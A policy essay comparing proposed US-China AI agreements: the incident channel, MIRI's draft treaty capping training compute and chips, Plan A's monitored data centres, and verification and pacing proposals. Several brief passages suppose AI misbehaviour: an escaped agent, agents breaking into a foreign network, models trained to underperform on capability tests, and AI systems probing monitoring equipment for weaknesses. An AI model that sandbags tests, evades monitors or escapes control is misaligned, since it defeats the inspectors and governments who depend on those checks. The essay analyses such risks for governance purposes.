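Before the United States and China agreed on their incident channel in September, Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Stan notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) that the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Without a definition, either government could keep quiet about an escaped agent and later say it hadn't thought the case serious enough to report.

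Even with a definition, the channel would carry only news of past events. It gives no notice of training runs or tests, and neither government has a right to check what the other reports. It could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network and Beijing took it for a deliberate attack, but Washington would first have to learn what the agents had done.

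The channel was not yet working in mid-November. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two sides still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent had said they would use the coming summit to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and to share methods for testing advanced AI.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent announced one addition, an agreement between the presidents that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. The state-run Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major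 breakthrough. Neither Bessent nor the Global Times report announced that the incident channel had opened.

The military pledge restricts how the two countries use AI but leaves them free to develop it. It would also be very hard to verify, because a satellite photograph of a missile launch cannot show whether an officer or a computer ordered it. Stronger checks would need American consent to some form of international oversight, and the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

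## A draft treaty that caps training runs and requires notice

No law or promise in force in 2026 limits the size of a training run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has drafted an international agreement that would. MIRI wants to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which its draft defines as an AI so far above human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement says that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. Many researchers put the risk lower. In a 2023 survey that MIRI cites, 38% of respondents saw at least a one in ten chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. MIRI argues that a one in ten chance would be enough to justify a halt.

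The draft has two versions, which use the same thresholds. The earlier one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is online and accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The later one is the paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI published in November 2025 and has since revised.

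| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| A run below 10²² FLOP | Free of notice and approval |
| A run from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Notice before the start, then monitoring |
| A run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The cap is low enough to stop frontier training altogether, though companies could go on running the models they already have. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. The example run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 310 times the limit, and its 100,000-chip cluster would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the cap. Developers had openly released the weights of many of these, and nobody can recall those copies. MIRI added the separate limit on further training to stop people from greatly improving such models.

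The draft treaty sets its cap below the current frontier for two reasons. Nobody can tell in advance at what size a model becomes dangerous, and a low cap leaves some margin in case training methods improve. The proposal describes its numbers as guesses that need more study.

### Notice, approval and orders to stop

The book version of the treaty requires a government to report any middle-band training run on its territory to a new international agency before the run starts. The report contains all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. The agency's staff get supervised access to the training data, and the agency can refuse the run if that access is inadequate. It also approves in advance a set of small changes the developer may make during the run. It can ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) during the run and for the finished model afterwards.

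The report MIRI proposes would give a checker far more to compare with what the chips do than the European notice does, but it would also expose the developer's most valuable secrets. In the book version, the agency keeps declarations confidential unless it finds a violation. In the paper, the technical body that receives them must pass everything, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, so each government could receive training code from the other country's companies. The paper also calls for precautions to protect trade secrets, which are hard to reconcile with unfiltered sharing.

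In the book version, a run is approved automatically if the agency doesn't answer within 30 days, which protects developers from an agency that never replies. The agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time, though governments can appeal against excessive delays. But an overworked agency would let through runs that nobody had examined. The workload could be heavy because even modest clusters could generate many reports. At the speeds used earlier, 1,000 H100s perform 10²² FLOP in about seven hours.

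The revised paper replaces the 30-day rule with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. A backlog would hold up permitted work, and either government could delay a rival's run by withholding approval. The paper's commentary still describes the middle band as requiring "reporting but not approval", so MIRI will have to decide whether these runs need approval.

In both versions, the authorities can pause a run they have already allowed, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. The pause lasts until they judge it safe to continue. A government that discovers a run above the cap must stop it and report it.

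The book version also has no explicit rule for adding up consecutive training runs on the same model. A developer could split training into a hundred runs of just under 10²² FLOP each and reach almost 10²⁴ FLOP without sending a report, though inspectors at the cluster might notice.

### Who decides

The book's version of the treaty puts a central agency in charge. The paper's version relies mainly on the United States and China, which would check each other with their own intelligence services and share information through a technical body.

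| | Book version | Revised paper |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China at first, with room for others |
| Council decisions | Mostly by majority | By consensus |
| Approval of a run in the middle band | Automatic after 30 days' silence | In writing, from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training methods in the middle band | The agency reviews the code | Only methods on an approved list |
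| Challenge inspections | A majority of the council must agree | Every council member must agree |

The paper's arrangement suits governments that wouldn't trust an international agency to judge their main rival. Its weakness, shown in the last row, is that if American intelligence suspected a secret cluster in China, the council could order an inspection only with China's vote. MIRI modelled its procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the accused state no such veto. Under the book version, a majority could order an inspection over the objection of the accused state, which would have to open the site within 24 hours. But in both versions, the inspected state must approve the members of the inspection team.

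### Sixteen chips

Both versions require governments to place every covered chip cluster in a declared facility. A cluster is covered if its combined speed exceeds that of 16 H100s. Chips count together if they are in the same place, have fast links between them or work on the same task. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would stay within the limit, but a third in the same building would exceed it. The paper adds a limit on the chips' total memory to make it harder to spread one training run over many small sites.

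Governments would have 120 days to find their covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips. The register would list where the chips are, what type they are, how many there are and how they are connected, along with serial numbers where available. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed, since an owner might otherwise report chips as scrap and repair them later.

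Owners could keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely. Inspectors would monitor the declared chips continuously, using tools such as cameras, power measurements and repeated computations. If they couldn't establish what a cluster was doing, its operator would have to switch it off.

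The limit of 16 is meant to make an illegal run on undeclared chips impractically slow. At half the peak speed used earlier, which applies to 16-bit numbers, 16 H100s perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

Dividing the two thresholds by this speed gives

10²² / (8 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks

10²⁴ / (8 × 10¹⁵) = 125 million seconds, or about four years

MIRI's own estimates are half as long, at 7.3 days and two years, because MIRI assumes the developer uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. Under either assumption, someone with undeclared chips could secretly do a training run that should have been reported, but would need years to do one large enough to be banned.

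### How long a fixed cap holds

The main objection to a fixed cap is that developers keep improving their algorithms and data, which lets them reach the same capability with fewer operations. A run that complies with the cap can therefore produce a more capable model each year. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes that a compute cap alone would not pause AI development, even if it were set below the size of today's runs.

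MIRI uses an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. Other estimates put the yearly factor at about 6, or even 16 to 60, and at those rates the cap would be useful for a much shorter time. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate MIRI cites, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the required computation by a factor of 7.2.

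Suppose governments want to prevent anyone from matching a model that takes 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If the cap stays at 10²⁴ and the yearly gain is a factor of 3, a compliant run catches up after

log(310) / log(3) ≈ 5.2 years

Governments could instead lower the cap each year by the same factor as the gain. The cap would soon reach 10²² FLOP, below which the draft does not regulate runs. The limit on undeclared chips would have to fall at the same rate, from 16 H100s towards one.

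| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until a 10²⁴ run matches today's 3.1 × 10²⁶ run | Years until a falling cap reaches 10²² | Years until the chip limit falls from 16 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.2 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 6× | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 16× | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 60× | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Even at the slowest rate, governments would have to treat a single high-end chip as a covered cluster within three years. The MIRI team accepts that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

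The table assumes that research continues at its present speed, which it probably wouldn't under the agreement. Developers could no longer use a large run to find out which ideas from small experiments hold up. Some gains may come from training small models on the outputs of bigger ones, and that source would shrink if nobody could train bigger models. But Scher's evidence suggests that developers can work out many improvements on just a few chips, so the cap would slow these gains without ending them.

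### Lower thresholds and limits on research

The first of MIRI's two answers to this objection is to let the authorities change the thresholds. They would test models from permitted runs to see how much capability a given amount of computation now produces, and lower the limits if necessary. Under the If Anyone Builds It version, the head of the agency could make a change immediately if delay posed a security risk, but it would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. In the paper, the technical body can change the thresholds, but the United States and China each have a veto, so a government whose companies were doing well under the old cap could block a lower one.

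The second part restricts research that makes training more efficient. The book version covers any improvement to frontier training methods that would raise capability or efficiency, as well as all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The revised paper restricts research only if it would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify, and it exempts work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis. This would allow more useful work, but permitted research would be hard to separate from restricted research, because a method that trains a medical model more efficiently may also work for a general one. Both versions also restrict research into better AI chips, because a cluster of more efficient chips would use less power and be easier to hide.

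Checking compliance with these restrictions would depend mainly on watching people. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and, if needed, asylum. MIRI's authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that only a few hundred are critical to frontier work, which is few enough to monitor. However, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

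Under the paper's proposal, Chinese and American officials would conduct the interviews, but the researcher's own government could supervise the interviews. A researcher who knew of a secret state project would be unlikely to reveal it with an official from that state in the room. The asylum offer would help only researchers who could leave the country.

The approved list of training methods gives inspectors something more tangible to check. If they find an unfamiliar method in a declared run, someone has probably done restricted research. This would catch a careless developer, but one who wanted to hide a discovery could use approved methods in declared runs and save the new one for an undeclared cluster or for after the agreement ended. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that intelligence services would probably notice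 a large secret effort but might miss a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers.

Research limits also face legal obstacles. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates the right to free speech. It might have done so in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case. A ban on publishing AI research would affect many more people, most of them working on ordinary products.

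### Is the chip limit too low?

Another objection is that a limit of 16 chips burdens small users for little gain in safety. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need more than 1,200 years to match the example run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 120 years if training became ten times more efficient. With the same efficiency gain, 64 chips would need about 30 years, which is longer than many people would expect the agreement to last. A 64-chip limit would also spare more university laboratories and small companies, since 16 H100s cost only about $500,000 in 2025.

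This objection depends on the assumption that models become dangerous at today's frontier, but MIRI's ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, which 64 chips could reach in a year. A tenfold efficiency gain would also take only about two years if efficiency tripled each year, or seven months if it grew 60-fold each year. So the disagreement is mostly about whether models trained with between 10²⁴ FLOP and the current frontier's compute are dangerous. People who think today's models are safe enough could accept a higher cap and therefore a higher chip limit.

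A low limit is also harder to enforce. MIRI's authors expect intelligence services to find clusters of 100,000 H100s easily and clusters of 10,000 without much trouble. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. The text of the agreement allows 120 days for registering clusters, but their timetable doesn't reach clusters of 16 chips until the second year. Many small clusters could therefore be in violation for a year or more only because nobody had registered them yet, and inspectors would struggle to tell slow owners from dishonest ones.

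But raising the limit to a size that intelligence services can reliably find would defeat the cap. At the speeds used earlier, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. MIRI's authors say the limit may have to fall to eight H100s.

### Relaxing the cap or leaving the agreement

MIRI's agreement has no end date, and MIRI thinks a halt might have to last for decades. It suggests lifting the restrictions when researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. MIRI would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored development project, but it leaves the exact conditions open.

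Finke examines how governments might settle those conditions, assuming the NATO countries and China have signed a treaty with a compute cap like MIRI's. Finke compares the exit terms of earlier agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ABM Treaty and START. None of them include a condition that would show the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. They mostly cover a state that wants to leave before then.

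According to Finke, a condition for raising the cap should above all track the level of danger. It should also, in order of importance, preserve the parties' freedom to leave, be easy to check and have precedents. These aims conflict. Everyone can tell when a fixed term has expired, but the date doesn't depend on how safe AI has become. Progress in safety research is a much better guide, but experts may disagree on whether it is sufficient. A period without serious AI accidents would be fairly easy to confirm, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident, and safe use of small models doesn't prove that larger ones would be safe.

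Finke therefore recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising the cap. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This favours a party that wants to resume development, because it could reject every proposal and wait for the agreement to expire. Under MIRI's agreement, the cap stays until the council agrees to lift it, which favours whichever power is more worried about AI.

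A fixed term also encourages developers to prepare for its end. As Finke points out, companies expecting the cap to lapse could get ready to expand as soon as it did, much as the United States and the Soviet Union used the time before the 150-kiloton limit took effect. If better algorithms also tripled training efficiency each year, a compliant run after five years would match a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, so a fixed cap would have lost most of its effect by the time the parties had to decide on its future.

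Both proposals let a state withdraw early if extraordinary events endanger its "supreme interests", a phrase from older arms control treaties. The United States used such a clause to leave the ABM Treaty in 2002. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. Members would need to be free of the cap before that country overtook them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take twelve. If no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

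MIRI's draft agreement requires a state to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing. During that year, the state must hand over or disable all its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the agreement allows the remaining members to sabotage or bomb its AI hardware as a last resort. A government that leaves in order to develop advanced AI is unlikely to give up its chips first. MIRI acknowledges this problem, noting that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. MIRI also mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, but leaves them out of the draft.

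Finke's four-month figure would not suit MIRI's cap. It assumes a limit close to the size of a current frontier run, which a country outside the agreement could reach only by building a huge new data centre. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, that country would need only about 1,000 H100s for a month, and could put them in an existing building. Finke notes that construction times could be shorter for the smallest data centres that an agreement restricts. By the same reasoning, the notice period would also have to be shorter, leaving the other members less time to respond when one decided to leave.

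## A US-China plan to move AI chips into monitored data centres

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes that the United States and China let frontier training continue, at a pace they set together, in data centres that both can inspect. MIRI's draft would stop frontier training altogether. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, calls its proposal Plan A and presents it as a year-by-year story. In the story, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, a year before AI systems would otherwise have taken over AI research completely, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. When Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced *AI 2040* on 9 July, they described it as a recommendation and not a prediction.

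The story assumes an unusually wise American government, but every other country in it acts in its own interest. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the authors think China would agree because it also fears losing control of AI and, being behind, would benefit from an enforced tie. The post is well informed but not neutral, since the blog's writer contributed some of the plan's text and has recommended grants to organisations building the verification tools.

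### From the chip factory to the whitesite

The plan begins with new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few, such as TSMC, Intel and SMIC, can manufacture them. The two governments would order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check that they did. A state that wanted to add to a hidden stock of chips would then need smuggled chips or a secret factory.

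Next, the governments would search for existing chips. Finally, they would move almost all chips, old and new, into licensed data centres called whitesites, where each country's auditors could inspect the other's operations. A whitesite is a declared site in the sense used for nuclear tests, except that it would also host ordinary business computing.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists the rules for each part of the supply chain.

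| Covered by the rule | What Plan A would require |
|---|---|
| Chip factories | Register with the government and accept inspections |
| Buyers of chips | Register, accept inspections and get permission before reselling |
| Data centres | Register, accept inspections and meet strict standards against cyber-attack |
| Data centres that train AI | Enter basic facts, such as the size of training runs, in a public database, and be able to prove what code they run |
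| The chips themselves | Eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt their work |

These rules do not specify whether an operator must enter a run in the database before starting it. If operators could enter it afterwards, the other country would depend on its auditors and instruments for any warning. The plan includes software switches for halting, which MIRI's draft leaves out.

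The verification tools don't exist yet in a form that governments could install. Astral Codex Ten expects them to take one to two years to build. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan, put the initial hardware at less than $10 billion and the added cost of each new data centre at 0.1–1%. The delay may matter more than the price. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, writes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites until the tools were ready. He describes himself as a non-expert, but governments that signed before the tools were built would have to choose between idle data centres and one or two years of weak checks.

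### The chips the search would miss

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, though nobody has carried out such a search. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of these chips sit in data centres the size of small cities, which use whole power stations' worth of electricity, and inspectors would trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that their owners could declare. If both figures are right, a search could reach 98.5% by finding almost all the large sites and none of the small ones.

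A small error in the estimate would greatly change the number of hidden chips. If the search found 97% of the chips rather than 98.5%, twice as many would remain hidden. Sales records are also least reliable for smuggled chips, which a covert project would be most likely to use.

The plan's scenario makes it possible to work out what the missing chips could do. It assumes that the world has computing power equal to about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, with roughly half of it used for AI research and development. In one branch, a covert project has the equivalent of 500,000. That is 1.5% of 33 million, which would fit if the percentage refers to China's own chips and China then held about a sixth of the world total. At the speeds used earlier, 500,000 H100s perform

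500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 = 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second

If a search missed this many chips, they could repeat the example run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 18 days and would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in less than an hour and a half. Such a search would be far too weak to enforce that limit.

It might still be enough for Plan A, because the covert project would have to outpace declared developers who have about 200 times as much computing power for research. The AI Futures Project calculates that the hidden chips would need a little over a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, and give their owner a decisive advantage. But the story has eleven years between the deal and superintelligence, so the estimate leaves little room for error.

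A sudden breakthrough could shorten that decade. In the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reader asked whether the model of covert projects allowed for a rush to build a much more efficient, brain-like design. Another commenter argued that abrupt improvements that work with far less computing power than the frontier have been rare, and said they had seen no argument that Plan A would put more effort into finding them. To make up for a 200-fold disadvantage, a covert project would need between two and three gains as large as the transformer's factor of 7.2, and would have to keep them all secret. That seems unlikely, but past breakthroughs are a poor guide if the covert project has AI systems that can do research themselves.

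### A ceiling that rises

Under Plan A, the two countries would limit how capable AI models may be and raise the limit at the same time and by the same amount. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training models and selling access to them. In the scenario, developers speed up in the early 2030s, then pause in the middle of the decade, when their models are about as capable as the best human experts. These models then work on AI alignment inside the guarded data centres. Around 2040, once experts are confident that aligned systems exist, humans give those systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons.

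A ceiling on capability would not become less strict as training methods improve, unlike a fixed cap on computation. But it is harder to check in advance, because inspectors learn what a model can do mostly by testing it once it exists. The two governments would also have to agree on the tests, and a developer might train a model to do badly on them.

Astral Codex Ten defends raising the ceiling, despite the risk, rather than holding it where it is. It argues that the agreement would be unlikely to last, citing the ends of New START and the Iran deal. Meanwhile, a covert project would be catching up. The plan is therefore for the two countries to get what they need from the deal within a decade or two.

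Better technology would also defeat the tracking system in the end. Once someone can train a dangerous model on the kind of hardware a university owns, a few scattered machines are enough to break the agreement. Astral Codex Ten expects this to take a few decades, which looks optimistic at the present rate of progress. If training efficiency triples each year, as MIRI assumes, 64 H100s could match the work of the 100,000-chip cluster in

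log(100,000 / 64) / log(3) ≈ 6.7 years

If a dangerous model would take 1,000 times as much computation as the example run, the answer is still only 13 years, even ignoring improvements in the chips. For tracking to work for several decades, algorithms would have to improve much more slowly than they do now. The plan is meant to slow them, and it favours making models more capable by adding chips, partly because a covert project can copy a new algorithm but can't copy a chip. Astral Codex Ten concedes that stopping algorithmic progress completely could require measures that look authoritarian.

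### Publishing the research

Auditors who count chips and operations learn how much computation a developer has done, but not what its researchers have discovered. Scher found that many discoveries come from experiments too small to confine to declared sites. The AI Futures Project therefore wants developers to make all AI research public, so that other governments can understand what is happening and enforce safety rules.

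*Total research transparency would be nice*, a response to the plan on the blog Planned Obsolescence, supports this part of it. The post's subtitle gives the reason: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". A government can't ask for limits on a dangerous line of research if only the company doing it knows about the danger. When several companies publish what they find, their rivals and outside scientists can also look for warning signs.

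Publication would also help with verification. An unfamiliar method in a declared run would be suspicious, as it would be under MIRI's list of approved methods, and thousands of outside researchers could help to interpret it. Each country would also be less afraid that the other's declared laboratories were secretly far ahead.

This would seriously harm companies, because rivals everywhere could study their methods, and the authors want dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the frontier. The people running the covert project could also read everything that the others published. If an open laboratory found a way to halve the cost of training, the 500,000 hidden chips would become twice as useful.

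### Detecting a breach in time

The declared chips may be more dangerous than the hidden ones. Under Plan A, each country would have the world's published research and tens of millions of chips on its own territory. A government could expel the auditors and use its whitesites to race ahead. Plan A's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can destroy the other's AI hardware if the other breaks the deal.

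Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this threat might not work quickly enough. If the other country took several days to detect the breach, the intelligence explosion might already be over. Or the government that broke the deal might copy its new model and research to a safe place just before losing its data centres, then start the race to rebuild with a large lead. It could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. Forethought suggests giving all AI systems safeguards that make them refuse this work, though a government preparing to break the agreement would have a strong reason to remove those safeguards.

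IAEA inspectors can work with periodic visits because making bomb parts takes at least a week. If an intelligence explosion could happen within days, periodic visits to whitesites would be useless, and the instruments would have to raise an alarm almost immediately. The halting software could act faster than a military attack, unless the host had disabled it. So the plan's safety depends heavily on a device that engineers have not yet built. The host would have possession of the device and the most reason to tamper with it.

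### Who would have to trust whom

Supporters describe the agreement as "trustless", meaning it would work even if each country expected the other to cheat. Friedman disagrees in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that each government would still have to trust the first declarations of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, and the bodies that classify activities and settle disputes. It would also have to trust the other side not to use inspections for spying. He adds that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as its leaders and relative power change.

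Friedman is right that "trustless" is an overstatement. Even by the plan's estimate, a state could hide 1.5% of its chips. Iran's case supports his argument about staying in a deal, since the United States left while Iran was complying. But the plan doesn't assume that the agreement would last indefinitely, which is why it aims to reach aligned AI within about a decade. Better monitoring could also remove one common reason for leaving, the fear that the other side is secretly cheating.

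Other critics focus on the people who would run the system. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* calls the plan the best blueprint so far but argues that its weakest point is human conduct, not technology. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. One possible reply is that the plan is a recommendation, not a forecast, but that doesn't help a government decide whether to spend years preparing for a deal it may never get.

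*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that an attempt to carry out the plan would fail by the plan's authors' own standards. They replied that they had debated how much structure to give the regulations and had deliberately kept it light. Beyond open research and the threat to destroy hardware, governments would handle problems case by case. The authors offered to adopt a better design for international institutions if someone proposed one. This makes the plan more adaptable, but it leaves open who would decide that a breach was serious enough to justify destroying another country's data centres. MIRI's draft at least names a council, though its members could block each other.

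Many readers also objected that the plan would create a worldwide surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten answers that the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax similarly, through registered factories, registered pharmacies and inspections, and that a month's supply still costs $14. The comparison is fair for chip factories and large data centres, which are few, but less convincing for a search that has to find small clusters. It is also limited because no foreign government can stop an American pharmacy from selling Xanax.

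### Narrower proposals

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from some employees of AI companies in July 2026, asked for less than Plan A. It called on governments to pace frontier AI development. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, responded with *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a list of preparations that would make sense even if the danger turned out to be small. In it, Fist, Khan and colleagues find good evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research. They are less sure how much automation would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be, and they haven't decided whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks.

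If pacing became necessary, Fist and colleagues would first have the government define the level of automated research that poses severe risks. If a company passed that level, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. They want any policy to neither disadvantage cautious companies and countries nor create a regulator that a few companies could capture. They also worry that without preparation, a public backlash could produce cruder measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

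They recommend faster work on verification technology for agreements between parties that don't trust each other. In the full Institute for Progress report, they also ask AI companies to publish information on how far they have automated their research, and ask Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. None of these measures would oblige China to declare anything. Fist and colleagues also want the United States to extend its lead over China to gain time and negotiating influence. A larger lead might make an enforced tie more attractive to Beijing, but it might also make Beijing suspect that Washington wanted a deal only on terms that preserved the lead.

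*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Dean and Larsen, who earlier co-wrote Plan A, proposes a way to check a change in how AI companies use their chips. Each company would keep a database of all its computing work, recording the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the kind of work, the user, the model and the data for each entry. The company would then sort the work into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the shares. In the paper's example, pacing reduces the share of a company's computing power used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%, and 51% then goes to serving customers.

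This resembles the material accounts that the IAEA checks, with chip-hours in place of plutonium. Dean and Larsen admit that a basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with further measures. If that means six percentage points of all computing power, a company that reported using 20% for new capabilities could really be using 26%. For a company with a million H100s, six points would be 60,000 chips, enough to perform 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Such an audit could confirm a broad change in how a company used its chips, but it could miss a secret run more than half the size of the example.

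In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) start from what each side could show the other. The group, which includes Chinese and Western researchers, examines how governments could turn their goals for AI into specific claims that someone can check. For example, an inspector could check a claim that a named cluster ran no training job above 10²⁶ FLOP between two dates, but not a promise to develop AI responsibly.

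Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches to checking such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and treat them as complementary. For the cluster in the example, an auditor might interview its staff and read its records. A technical test might show that the declared code produced the declared model, and devices built into the data centre might measure what the chips were doing. An operator who lied would have to make all three kinds of evidence consistent.

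The paper addresses a problem that Friedman raises about Plan A, the need to trust the monitoring hardware, but it does not propose a cap or a transfer of chips to whitesites. If American engineers designed a monitoring device alone, Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect that it also collected secrets, and Americans would suspect the same of a Chinese device. Shih and colleagues therefore consider how the two countries could research verification methods that both would trust. That work could begin before they agree on any limit, and it would shorten the one to two years that Plan A allows for building the tools.

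## An agreement to give warning of large training runs

Governments that cannot agree on a limit might still agree to warn each other before they act, as the United States and Russia do with missile launches. Daley examines a similar agreement for AI, under which the United States and China would have to declare every training run above a set size before it began and allow monitoring while it went on. A declared run could be as large as its developer wanted, so neither country would have to slow down. Each would be less likely to face a sudden advance by the other and have to respond in a hurry.

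### Who keeps the records and who sees them

Each government would pass laws requiring AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to record how they use their chips, in a form that shows later tampering. Specified parts of these records would go to a technical secretariat governed jointly by the two countries. Its staff would compare them with chip inventories and the results of other monitoring. If the evidence suggested a violation, they could request managed access, a visit during which the host may conceal secrets unrelated to the suspected violation. The secretariat would therefore see much less than the joint body in the MIRI draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), which would pass everything it received to both governments.

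Daley doesn't specify how large a training run must be to be covered. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, the level in President Biden's order. The 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier example would pass that level on the 29th day of its 90-day run. A secretariat that received records once a month might notice an undeclared run at about that point. If it then spent two months arranging a visit, the run would be over and the developer could have copied the model. Daley therefore wants monitoring during the run, a fast procedure for challenges, and consequences that both governments have accepted in advance. These could start with closer inspection and go as far as suspending access to each other's markets.

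An agreement between only two governments would not cover training runs in other countries. Some Chinese companies already use American chips abroad, and Daley acknowledges that a real agreement would need the cooperation of the states that host those chips. The United States would also need a new law, since no federal rule now requires companies to report training runs. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo makes a similar point about the incident channel, that each government has to make its own companies report to it before it can warn the other.

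### When both governments would want a warning

According to Daley, both sides gain from advance warning if they expect development to continue, if neither thinks a short lead would become a lasting monopoly, and if the harm from an emergency response to a surprise would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. Panda and McKeon describe a similar problem in the nuclear field, where uncertainty about a rival's capabilities made governments more likely to plan for the worst case.

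A simple calculation shows why the leading country is harder to persuade. Suppose both governments think the United States has a 70% chance of making the next major advance first. Whoever makes it in secret gains an amount G, and the other side loses an amount C, including the cost of an emergency effort to catch up. Suppose also that advance warning would remove both the gain and the loss. The United States is then better off with warning if

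0.3 × C > 0.7 × G, or C > 2.3 × G

and China is better off if

0.7 × C > 0.3 × G, or C > 0.43 × G

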